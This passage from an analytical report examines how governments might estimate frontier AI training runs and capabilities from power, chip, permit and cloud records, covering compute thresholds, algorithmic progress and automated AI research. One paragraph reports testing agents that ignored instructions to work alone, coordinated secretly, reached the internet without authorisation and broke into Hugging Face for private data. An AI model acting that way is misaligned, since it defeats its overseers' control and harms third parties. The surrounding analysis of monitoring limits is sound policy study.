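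Suppose a developer splits a run across six sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents each. In 90 days, each site would perform about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, below the threshold in California and New York. Together they would perform 3.7 × 10^26, well above it. The distance between sites would probably slow the run, although nobody outside the companies knows by how much. If the chips averaged 30 percent of their peak speed instead of 40, the total would still be 2.8 × 10^26. Each site would draw roughly 10 MW, about the size at which Koopmanschap and Barten expect data centers to become hard to find.

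Splitting the run does not reduce the number of chips the developer has to buy or rent. Vendor invoices and cloud accounts for the whole company would still add up to 60,000 H100-equivalents. If the distance between sites slows training, the developer needs more chips to finish the same run on time. If it rents from several cloud companies, someone has to add up the accounts, as in the scheme that Seferis and Fist propose. The company-wide total remains an upper limit on the size of the largest run, because it doesn't show whether the six sites worked on one model or on six.

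Fibre contracts and traffic between sites can help show whether the sites could pre-train one model together, since they would struggle to do so without a fast connection. These records are less help with reinforcement learning, because a site that only writes attempts at tasks can send them over a much slower connection to the site that adjusts the weights. An official therefore can't leave a site out of the total just because it lacks a fast link to the others.

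## Judging what a model can do from the size of its training run

An official who has estimated the size of a training run still has to judge what the finished model can do. Developers face a similar question before they commit months of chip time, and they answer it partly by training small models and measuring how performance changes with size.

Researchers usually measure loss, a score for how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, such as the next word of a sentence. Loss falls along a smooth curve as training computation grows, because more computation lets the developer train a larger model on more text. Researchers call these curves scaling laws. A developer that keeps its methods the same can use the curves to predict the loss of a much larger model than any it has trained.

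Loss is only loosely related to what a government wants to know. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes how training computation correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. Because none of these correlations is perfect, the paper calls computation "a very crude proxy for risk". *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) notes that scaling laws have held only for loss, and that scores on particular tasks often follow no regular curve. Coding is an exception, and has improved fairly predictably as computation grew ten-billion-fold. Some sudden jumps in scores come from how answers are marked. An answer to a maths question is either right or wrong, so a model can get steadily closer to solving a problem long before its score changes.

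### Predicting the ability of a model nobody has seen

Researchers can also relate computation directly to benchmark scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts the results of many tests on one scale and uses a relation of this form:

capability = *k* × log(training FLOP) + *b*

The term *k* is the capability a developer gains each time it multiplies its FLOP by a given amount, and *b* is the quality of its methods and data.

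The relation works well when *b* barely changes. In 2024 Meta released eight Llama 3 language models of very different sizes within eight months, so its methods had little time to improve. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* fits a curve to those models and uses it to predict how much better OpenAI's GPT-4.5 should be than GPT-4, since GPT-4.5 used ten times as much pre-training computation. GPT-4.5 did as well as the curve predicted, or slightly better.

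For an undisclosed model, the official may have a fair estimate of the FLOP but no way to look up *b*, which differs between developers, keeps changing, and doesn't appear in any permit or invoice. In one of Hooker's examples of how much *b* can matter, Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion weights, easily beat Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. Even *k* is uncertain. The main estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* relies on 12 models from three generations of Llama, according to *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong.

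### Computation as a first filter

The European, Californian and New York laws apply the relation in its simplest form, by setting a number of FLOP and placing duties on developers that exceed it. Heim and Koessler defend this as a first filter. They argue that computation tracks capability, but much of their case is practical. A developer can calculate the size of a run before starting it, when there is no model to test. A cloud company can check the number without seeing the developer's code or data. A high threshold also spares small companies, because a 10^26 FLOP run cost about $70 million in 2024 by Heim and Koessler's estimate. A FLOP count is harder to cheat on than a test. With the same methods, a developer that uses fewer FLOP gets a worse model, but it could quite easily train a capable model to do badly on a test.

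Some proponents of compute thresholds want to use them only to select models for closer examination. They think the safety measures a model needs should then depend on tests of the model itself, and that a developer whose model turns out to be harmless should be able to drop its precautions. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* takes the same position and describes a threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny".

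Hooker thinks compute thresholds as governments have written them are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". No government has explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. Developers can also improve a finished model by giving it tools, longer inputs or better instructions, which adds little or no training computation. They can manipulate their way around a threshold too. For example, a developer could avoid the 2023 executive order's lower threshold for biological models by keeping biological sequences just under half of its training data. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* adds that a threshold gives developers a reason to find ways to use less computation.

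Heim and Koessler accept that improvements after pre-training can help a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training computation. But they argue that these gains have a limit, and that a small model is unlikely to skip several generations and catch up with one trained on far more computation. They also say that Hooker's essay misjudges what thresholds are for. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* similarly argues that although many large models may be harmless, regulators still need a way to choose which ones to test first.

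Heim and Koessler's advice to count only pre-training is out of date. They gave it because later fine-tuning usually took about 1 percent as much computation, but developers have since put much more computation into reinforcement learning.

Both sides think the FLOP count shouldn't be the only basis for judging how dangerous a model is, and both want thresholds to change over time. Hooker would examine the top 5 to 10 percent of models each year, ranked on an index of several measures that could include computation. Heim and Koessler would let regulators raise or lower the threshold as they learn more.

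An official looking for an undisclosed model is in a worse position than either defenders or critics of judging models by training size assume. The size of a training run makes sense as a first filter when a better test follows, but under Executive Order 14409 the developer decides whether to hand over the model. Without the model, the official has only the filter, and even its defenders advise against relying on it alone.

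### How fast methods improve

Algorithmic progress is the largest source of error in estimating a model's capability from its training FLOP. Analysts usually express this progress as the factor by which the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls each year. If the factor is 3, a level that took 9 × 10^25 FLOP last year takes 3 × 10^25 this year.

The best-known estimate of the rate, from a 2024 study of pre-training between 2012 and 2023, is also 3. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists two similar figures: a 2025 guess of about 4 by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and an estimate of about 3 from a study of falling prices for openly available models. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 6.

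Other estimates are far higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects published figures for pre-training that run from 1.1 to 300 a year. Its author's best guess for all stages of training is 10, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50, though he says he might give a different number on another day. Analysts have few models to work with, because developers seldom publish their training FLOP and most benchmarks become too easy within a few years. Some methods also assume that every company's algorithms are equally good at any given time. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could have made one Epoch AI researcher's estimate up to nine times too fast.

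The LessWrong analysis measures something slightly different, which it calls catch-up. This is how quickly anyone can reach a capability level after a leader has. The analysis uses scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which then averaged ten benchmarks, and Epoch AI's FLOP estimates for models released between 2023 and 2025. For each score level, it finds the models that got there with less computation than any before them and fits a line through them. The median across levels is a 16-fold reduction in computation a year. A weighted average gives 57, which the analysis rounds to 60.

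The individual levels range from about 2 to about 30,000 a year, which is a bad sign for the method. A critic suspected that two models with unusually inefficient training, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, had inflated the result. Removing both lowered the average to 44 but left the median at 16. Newer models may also be better prepared for the benchmarks, and many do more computation for each answer, which the training figures leave out. After considering other evidence, the author estimates 20, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

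Even the critic expected fast progress on this measure. The author and the critic both started from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model released in September 2025 and trained with an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. For a model with about the same score a year later, the author predicted 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP and the critic predicted 3 × 10^23, which is a 13-fold reduction. Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba show a similar pace. Qwen3-30B-A3B used about a tenth of the training computation of Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, but scored higher.

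Catch-up is faster than progress at the frontier partly because followers can distill a leader's model by training on its outputs. Epoch AI cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the larger model's performance with 3 percent of the computation. A follower's training run can therefore be small because it builds on a leader's large one. A rate of 3 to 6 suits a leading developer better, and 16 to 60 suits a company that is copying one.

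Part of the measured progress may also come from larger runs themselves. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. In a run of 10^15 FLOP, the transformer needed 6.3 times less computation to reach the same loss, and at 3 × 10^16 FLOP it needed 26 times less. If other improvements behave the same way, a small cluster gains less from new methods than the annual rates suggest. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and the paper extrapolates from them to 10^23 FLOP, which is 100,000 times larger.

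An Epoch AI article suggests that better training data explains much of the rest. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, and one supplier, Surge AI, has passed $1 billion in revenue. Electricity, permit, chip and cloud records would not include these purchases, but a government could ask for the supplier's invoices.

### Using last year's relation on this year's run

Suppose an official learned in December 2025 that a model trained with 10^26 FLOP was dangerously good at breaking into computers. A year later, the official wants to know how large a cluster it would take to train a similar model. The table assumes a 90-day run at 40 percent of 8-bit peak speed and, following Koopmanschap and Barten, 10 megawatts for every 10,000 H100-equivalents.

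| Reduction in computation per year | FLOP needed after one year | H100-equivalents | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 × 10^26 | 16,000 | 16 MW |
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 | 5,400 | 5 MW |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2,700 | 3 MW |
| 16 times | 6.3 × 10^24 | 1,000 | 1 MW |
| 60 times | 1.7 × 10^24 | 270 | 0.3 MW |

An official who kept using the old relation would look for 16,000 chips and overlook a site with 5,400. Even at the slowest rate, the site now draws less than 10 megawatts, the level at which Koopmanschap and Barten expect data centers to become hard to find. At 16 times a year, the run also falls below the European Union's threshold. At 60 times a year, it would fit on fewer than the 758 H100s that bring a foreign data center under the November export rule.

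The lowest and highest rates differ by a factor of 20 after one year. After two years they imply 9-fold and 3,600-fold reductions, which differ by a factor of 400. The uncertainty in OpenAI's chip count is about a quarter. An official with a limited budget would therefore learn more from a recent test of a model whose FLOP are known than from a better electricity meter.

Ignoring improvements in training methods makes a leading developer's models look weaker than they are. If methods become 3 to 6 times more efficient each year, a 10^26 FLOP run in December 2026 is equivalent to a run of 3 to 6 × 10^26 FLOP using the previous year's methods. *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the largest training runs grow about 5 times a year, so ignoring a year of better methods causes roughly as large an error as ignoring a year of growth in the runs.

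*The Closing Window* (2026), which gives the range of estimates as 3 to 60, concludes that governments would have to keep lowering any threshold to cover the same capabilities, and that sooner or later a dangerous model could come from a cluster too small for anyone to monitor. Epoch AI identifies Grok 3, from February 2025, as the first model in its data above 10^26 FLOP, and projected about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A lower threshold would also cover many more companies, most of them smaller.

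### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

GPT-4.5 performed about as well as expected for its size, and OpenAI seems to have been disappointed. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, says in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believes OpenAI considered it worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller Anthropic model. If OpenAI had kept scaling up its training runs as it had for earlier generations, GPT-5 would have needed around 10^27 FLOP for pre-training. OpenAI instead shrank the run and relied on post-training, which at that point improved results for far less money.

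Ordinary algorithmic progress could explain much of the outcome. Training of GPT-4.5 probably ended around September 2024, and GPT-5 came out about eleven months later. If algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 each year, a training run 2.7 times smaller than GPT-4.5's would have matched its capability by then.

In early 2025, an official with good records could have seen OpenAI's chips and research budget growing quickly and correctly predicted a better model. Someone who then learned the true size of GPT-5's training run from OpenAI's scheduling log would have made a worse prediction, because the run's smaller size suggested a weaker model. For a company at the frontier, total research computing was the better predictor, since it also covers the experiments that improve the methods.

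### DeepSeek

DeepSeek is a Chinese developer, so the domestic government in this case is China's. The company's December 2024 technical report on DeepSeek-V3 puts the final training run at about 2.8 million hours on H800 chips, or $5.6 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. According to the report, this figure excludes earlier research and experiments. Commentators compared it with the far larger budgets of American developers and concluded that frontier AI had become cheap. The research firm SemiAnalysis later estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation and had spent around $1.6 billion on servers.

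Both figures can be right, because one is the cost of a single run and the other is the cost of everything the company owned. The run used 2,048 chips for about two months. If SemiAnalysis is correct, that was about 4 percent of DeepSeek's chips. But SemiAnalysis is an outsider, and nobody has published DeepSeek's invoices to check its estimate against.

At the 15 to 35 percent of 16-bit peak speed that Denain and Wu assume, 2.8 million chip-hours amount to 1.5 × 10^24 to 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the thresholds in Europe, California and New York. The chips would have drawn about 2 megawatts, so Chinese electricity records would have shown an ordinary commercial customer. Vendor records might have shown tens of thousands of chips, enough for a far larger run, and an official who saw those records would have taken the company more seriously.

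The later DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp shows that the old relation between training compute and capability no longer holds. It scored 65.9 on the Artificial Analysis index. GPT-4, released two and a half years earlier, scored 21.5, although analysts estimate that its training run used more than 10^25 FLOP, at least two and a half times as much as DeepSeek's. An official still relying on the GPT-4 relation would have ranked the DeepSeek model below GPT-4. The gap in scores somewhat exaggerates the improvement, because the index favors tasks that developers had not yet begun to train for in 2023. The FLOP estimate for the DeepSeek model also probably leaves out post-training.

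Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* also uses DeepSeek-V3 as its example of progress on limited computing power. But DeepSeek was following others, so its success shows that a small run can approach a level of capability that others have already reached. It is weaker evidence that a small run could reach a new level.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because the model's capabilities had increased so much. It gave a limited group of partners access for defensive cybersecurity work. The federal order on classified capability tests followed in June.

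Some analysts doubt that Mythos Preview's leap in hacking ability was as large as it looked. It was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company network that Anthropic estimated would take an expert more than ten hours. But according to *How good is Mythos?*, Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had already completed 28 of the 32 steps in the best of its ten attempts. This is the scoring effect Heim and Koessler describe, in which gradual improvement looks sudden because the test counts only completed tasks. Sceptics quoted in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* add that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks, and its release caused no catastrophe. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, however, puts the overall jump at more than eight months of normal progress in two months.

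At the end of 2025 Anthropic was using about 1.19 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. If it had used 20 to 50 percent of them for one run, as OpenAI probably did with GPT-4.5, it could have performed 1.5 × 10^27 to 3.7 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days. An official with records of this capacity would have known that Anthropic could train a model well above any legal threshold, and had good reason to ask about it. But the official could not have predicted from the FLOP count that the model's hacking skills would cause more alarm than, say, its chemistry skills, because the same computation can go into either.

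Neither Epoch AI nor the developers appear to have published an estimate of the training computation of any closed 2026 model. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* found no reliable figures for recent models, but it quotes the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who speculated that Mythos used around 10^27 FLOP. A run of that size would be roughly in line with the long-term growth of training runs.

*My picture of the present in AI* estimates the compute used in an Anthropic training run. It starts from 300 megawatts, takes this to be 200,000 H100s, and assumes that they run for three months at 40 percent of 8-bit peak speed, which gives 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. An official working from an electricity record would take the same steps, so this estimate cannot confirm that the method works. Only Anthropic's own count of the compute it used could confirm that.

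## Running a finished model on little computing power

Anthropic can run the finished Claude Mythos Preview on a tiny part of the hardware it used to train the model. A finished model is a file of weights. If a model has a trillion weights and each is stored in one byte, the file takes up a terabyte and fits on an ordinary disk. The developer can copy it onto chips it already has and use it for research, software or hacking without an interconnection request, a permit, a chip purchase or a new cloud account. If those chips would have been busy anyway, the utility's meter records the same load as before.

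Officials can use electricity, permit, chip and cloud records to follow the growth of a large computing capacity, but the benefit or harm comes later, when someone runs a finished model on too little computing power to change those records. This is the most serious objection to judging AI capability from them. An incident in July 2026 suggests how few copies of a model can cause harm. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of roughly 1,200 agents, which are copies of a model that work through a task in many steps and use tools such as a command line. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI had told each agent to work alone. The agents instead coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorisation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain private information.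 A company of OpenAI's size can run 1,200 agents without requesting more power or buying more chips.

### What a thousand copies cost

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 copies of its best model around the clock, and each copy writes 50 tokens a second. Together they write 4.3 billion tokens a day. At a list price of $20 per million output tokens, a customer would pay about $86,000 for a day's output.

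The customer also pays for the tokens the model reads. Each time an agent runs a command, the model usually receives the whole history of its work along with the result, so an agent reads far more than it writes. Input costs $4 per million tokens, or $0.40 per million for text that the servers have recently processed and kept in memory. If each copy reads 50 tokens for every one it writes, and nine-tenths of that input qualifies for the lower price, reading adds about $164,000 a day and brings the daily bill to roughly $250,000. Without the discount, the input alone would cost $864,000 a day.

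Developers rarely publish how many tokens one of their chips can process, so an official has to estimate the number of chips indirectly, for example from the price. At $2 per H100-hour, $250,000 a day would rent about 5,200 H100s. If only half of the price pays for computing, as in the subtraction above, the figure is about 2,600.

In early 2025, DeepSeek published serving speeds for its own chat service. A server with eight H800 chips read about 73,700 tokens a second or wrote about 14,800. At those speeds, the thousand copies would need about 300 chips, most of them for reading. But DeepSeek's model uses only 37 billion weights for each token. A model that used a trillion would need about 27 times as many chips, or about 8,000. DeepSeek's service also wrote to each user at less than 50 tokens a second, which lets each chip serve more users at once.

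A third estimate starts from OpenAI's total computing power. Chan and colleagues put the company's inference capacity at about 10^13 tokens a day, of which the thousand copies would generate 0.04 percent. If inference uses half of OpenAI's estimated 1.74 million H100-equivalents, the copies need about 380 H100-equivalents. This figure is accurate only to an order of magnitude.

| Basis of the estimate | H100-equivalents | Share of OpenAI's 1.74 million | IT power |
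|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's serving speeds | 300 | 0.02% | 0.3 MW |
| OpenAI's total token capacity | 380 | 0.02% | 0.4 MW |
| List price, half of it for computing | 2,600 | 0.15% | 2.9 MW |
| DeepSeek's speeds, scaled to a trillion weights | 8,000 | 0.5% | 8.8 MW |

The power column uses OpenAI's 2025 ratio of 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. The highest of the four estimates is more than 25 times the lowest, but all of them are far smaller than the uncertainty in OpenAI's total, which is about a quarter of that total. A thousand H100-equivalents, near the middle of the range, are 0.06 percent of the company's chips. Even if the developer moved the copies to a separate building, the site would be smaller than the roughly 10 MW above which Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellite detection reliable.

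Chan and colleagues treat about 500,000 tokens as one researcher's working day, based on a test in which models wrote that much on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. By that measure, the thousand copies do about 8,600 researcher-days of work every day, or between 860 and 86,000 if the measure is off by a factor of ten either way. The comparison assumes that the model is as good as an expert, which today's models are not. OpenAI's newest model still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete.

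Bills of this size are already ordinary inside a frontier developer. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart showing that its median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. At that rate, 144 researchers spend as much as the thousand copies cost before counting input. The steepest rise began in late July, when Willison guesses that staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, the arrival of an unreleased model showed up in a record, but OpenAI kept that record itself and chose to publish it.

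### Hard problems solved on small budgets

The clearest evidence of what a model can do on a small budget comes from mathematics. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models on 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed or studied and that were still unsolved in August 2026. Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, chose conjectures that would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a human solved them. Each model had to write its proof or disproof in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. It had one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours.

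A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68, one in 15 hours for $218 and the other in 16 hours for $247. The other four models settled none. At $2 per H100-hour, $247 rents about eight H100s for 16 hours, and the run used fewer if OpenAI sells its models above cost. Eight H100-equivalents draw about 9 kilowatts.

Successes like these are cheap, but the failed attempts cost money too. With two successes in 68 attempts, the average cost per solution is roughly $10,000. Adamczewski and Bloom also made further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups. Astra settled five conjectures in all, including one that Erdős had posed in 1931, at a total cost of more than $220,000. Another 172 attempts on 56 other conjectures produced nothing. A university department would find $220,000 a lot of money, but it would rent only 110,000 H100-hours, which OpenAI's whole estimated capacity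 could supply in under four minutes.

By October 29, 2026, people and AI systems had settled 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of those solutions came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. Epoch AI complains that AI companies have disclosed little about the experiments behind their most impressive results. The October proofs may have cost far more than $300 each, but outsiders can't tell from the benchmark whether they did.

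Proofs also suit an agent with little computing power unusually well, because the agent can check its own work in Lean with almost no computation. Testing a new training method, by contrast, requires training a model.

### Capability added after training

Even defenders of compute thresholds accept that improvements after pre-training can raise a model's capability as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training computation would. Tom Davidson and colleagues reached a similar estimate in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) for techniques such as teaching a model to use a search engine or having it write many answers and pick the best. An official who knew the exact size of the original training run would therefore underestimate the improved model's capability.

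Longer reasoning similarly increases capability, because the model uses more computation on each answer. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) roughly estimates this effect using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. In the paper's economic model, one more point on the index is equivalent to 16 to 35 percent more inference computing. A model ten points behind another would then need about 4 to 20 times as much computing to do the same work. The estimate relies on old studies of different tasks, and it must fail at some point, since a weak model won't solve some problems however long it runs.

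These gains are not automatic. The Erdős agents had an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers and could delegate work to copies of themselves, but neither feature had improved accuracy over a plain agent in tests on an earlier set of conjectures. Longer runs can also stop helping. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their results levelled off once spending reached the low thousands of dollars per run. Human contributors' returns fell much more slowly.

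Longer reasoning takes more computing power, but it makes a model's use visible only when the reasoning is very long and the scale very large. If each task took ten times as much reasoning, a developer would need 10,000 copies to get through the same work. By the estimates in the table, these would occupy between 3,000 and 80,000 H100-equivalents, at most 5 percent of OpenAI's capacity. An official whose estimate of that capacity could be off by a quarter would struggle to detect this use. At a hundred times as much reasoning, the highest estimate reaches 800,000 H100-equivalents, nearly half of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025. The developer would then have to turn customers away, and someone would notice.

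### The trace that training leaves

Even if a leading model runs on little computing power, a company that trained it by itself needed many chips to train it. A company that never had access to tens of thousands of chips is therefore very unlikely to have trained a frontier model in secret, which leaves officials few companies to check. Permit and grid applications for a large site can also give early warning, because companies file them a year or more before the model exists.

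The trace proves only that the company could have trained such a model. The official can't tell from it when the run ended, whether the model was any good, or what the model is doing now. After a single training run, the developer can use the weights for years and keep improving the model with methods that need little computing power.

The reply also fails for anyone who obtains the weights without training. A thief who copies the weights, or a company that downloads published ones, needs only enough chips to run the model. A company that distills a leading developer's model does need to train, but its run can be small enough to go unnoticed. In these cases the large training run appears in someone else's records, possibly in another country.

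### Research by thousands of agents

A model's most far-reaching use might be automating its developer's own research, which needs much more computing power than running a thousand copies. Anthropic has reported running about 30,000 agents at once on one of its internal platforms. If each wrote 50 tokens a second and read 50 times as many, they would need between 9,000 and 240,000 H100-equivalents by the estimates in the table. That is 1 to 20 percent of the 1.19 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI thinks Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. The true figure is probably lower, because agents spend much of their time waiting for programs to finish. In the test that Chan and colleagues use, models wrote 500,000 tokens in up to eight hours, or about 17 a second.

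The agents' experiments also need chips, and adding more AI researchers would increase demand for experiments. Only a company with a large fleet of chips could automate research on this scale, so capacity records help show who could attempt it.

The same records would not show when a company had started running a model for its own staff. In July 2026 OpenAI said that the share of its research computing used to run coding models for its staff had grown 100-fold in six months, a figure that Cunningham and colleagues cite. A share cannot exceed 100 percent, so this one must have begun at 1 percent or less. This was a very large change in how OpenAI does research, but it moved chips from one job to another inside the company. Unless it also changed the total load, neither the utility nor the chip vendor could have seen it.

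Chan and colleagues warn that companies could automate much of their research without outsiders knowing. They find that the reporting rules in California, New York and the European Union either cover this automation poorly or fail to specify what companies must measure. Some developers publish figures voluntarily, but each chooses which ones.

### Better methods on the same chips

A developer could also use its AI researchers to find better training methods, train a better model on the same chips, and then use that model to find even better methods. Analysts disagree about whether this loop could put a company far ahead of its rivals without additional computing capacity.

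Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson, think that it could. They imagine that AI has taken over all of the research, and describe progress with an equation that economists use for the growth of technology:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here *A* measures how much a developer's software gets out of a given chip, and *E* is the amount of research labor. The term *λ* measures how much progress speeds up with more labor, and *β* measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Once AI does the research, *E* grows in proportion to *A*, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Progress then speeds up if the ratio *r* = *λ*/*β* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

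Chan and colleagues take their values from a 2025 study by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates of *r* for three fields of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. Chan and colleagues average these into a *λ* of 1.40 and a *β* of 1.01, and start from a doubling of training efficiency every 4.5 months. Each doubling then takes 76 percent as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as now.

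Nine doublings multiply efficiency by 512. Without buying any more chips, OpenAI would then be able to do with its 1.74 million H100-equivalents what would take 890 million today, more than 40 times the number in the world.

The calculation leaves out any shortage of computing power or data, and its inputs are weak. For two of the three fields, the 90 percent interval for *r* extends below 1. The estimates also come from years in which computing grew very fast, so some of the progress attributed to research may have come from the extra chips. *λ* is also oddly large. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains that the original theory keeps it at 1 or below because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If *λ* is 1 and *r* stays the same, the 17 months become about 23, so this affects the speed more than the conclusion.

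Training time is a bigger difficulty. On these figures the third doubling takes about 2.6 months and the ninth about two weeks, while a frontier training run can last three months or more. Developers would have to learn to train much faster, or keep improving one model without retraining it. Ord treats this as a general limit. He defines the generation time as the time needed to get from one model to its improved successor, and argues that accelerating growth would probably end when developers could no longer shorten it.

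### Why experiments might need more chips

The main counterargument is that new ideas are of little use until they are tested, and testing takes chips. If a developer has to test each new method at 1 percent of the size of its largest training run, a hundred tests use as much computing as the run itself, whether ten people or ten million AI researchers thought of the methods. Chan and colleagues accept that progress on fixed hardware could not accelerate without limit if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest runs. More efficient methods would not solve this by themselves, because they reduce the computing needed for tests and for the largest runs by the same factor.

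Nobody outside the companies knows whether experiments have to grow in this way. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already predict the behavior of large models from very small ones, and that AI researchers might learn to do so more accurately. But a small test may give the wrong answer about a method that works only at large scale, as the comparison between the transformer and the LSTM suggests.

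Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately extreme formula, in which a model's capability is its training computation multiplied by the quality of the methods or the training computation, whichever is smaller. Once the methods are good enough for the available chips, improving them further adds nothing until the developer gets more chips. They also give a reason to doubt that the real limit is so strict. Developers may have found methods that suit huge training runs because they expected to do them. A company that could not expand would have reason to look for methods that suit its size, as university researchers already do.

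Cunningham and colleagues also calculate whether the loop is strong enough to sustain itself now. Their condition multiplies three terms:

return on research × research gained per point of capability × points gained from better methods > 1

The first term compares the growth of algorithmic efficiency with the growth of research inputs. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the paper sets this term at 1. The third term is about 6.5, because making methods 2.7 times as efficient raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 6.5 points. The condition therefore holds if each additional point makes research at least 15 percent more productive.

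To see how close developers are to AI progress that sustains its own acceleration, the paper compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. It assumes that the earlier model gave engineers no clear productivity gain, and uses a later survey in which Anthropic's staff said Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded. The paper considers the fourfold figure very likely too high, and concludes that AI progress is not yet sustaining its own acceleration.

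That conclusion depends on uncertain numbers. *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year. If that is right and research inputs still triple, the threshold falls from 15 percent to about 7, and the 9 percent would be enough. But an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list suggests that staff account for only a third of the cost of research. If so, making them four times as productive raises total research effort by only about 60 percent, or 3 percent a point, which is below both thresholds.

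The gain per point is also rising. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to continue, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Two of them write in METR (2026) that they don't find the evidence for any single bottleneck overwhelming and cannot rule out a long, rapid acceleration. Chan and colleagues agree that the threshold lies ahead, though they think newer systems are probably approaching it. The two groups therefore disagree more about what happens after AI has taken over the research than about the present.

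An acceleration might also be real but short. If two stages of training each take half of the computing, and AI cuts one of them to a hundredth, the total falls by only about half, because the other stage needs as much as before. Cunningham and colleagues expect such spurts, especially in work that a computer can check quickly, such as making programs run faster. A developer could then pull ahead in mathematics and software without gaining much elsewhere.

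The cheapest way to settle part of the dispute may be to survey the managers who run the experiments. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking them how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, and both. If they say that twice the researchers would add hardly any progress, chips are the limit.

### What flat records would mean

An official may find that a developer's power, buildings, chips and rented capacity have not grown for a year. This is fairly reassuring if experiments need more chips as models improve. The developer's methods would still get better, but probably more slowly than before, and rivals that kept adding chips would tend to overtake it. The official could keep ranking developers by their total research computing, which predicted GPT-5 better than the size of its training run did.

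If better methods alone are enough to improve a developer's models, an official could learn very little about those models from the same records. A company whose software had become 512 times as efficient could have the same electricity bill as one whose research had stalled. The official would need to know how much of the company's research computing goes to running AI researchers, what fraction of the work they do and how fast training efficiency is improving. These figures are internal, and Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report them in a standard form.

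Even so, a company in the middle of such an acceleration would be unlikely to choose to keep its capacity flat. Cunningham and colleagues expect that additional computing would then bring high returns. Large sites can take years to build, so much of any new capacity might not be running 17 months later. The official would be more likely to see a burst of orders, leases and grid requests while the company's fleet had hardly grown, although speculative requests might hide that burst in a queue like the one in Texas. The company might also take chips away from its customers, in which case the traffic it serves would fall while its electricity use stayed the same.

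No leading American developer has yet provided a test of the view that experiments need ever more chips. OpenAI's capacity has been growing about fourfold a year, so its methods and its chips have improved together, and outsiders cannot tell how much one depended on the other. A forced pause in construction might separate the two. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026. If such opposition or a power shortage held a developer's capacity level for a year, and its models kept improving at the old rate, that view would become much harder to defend.
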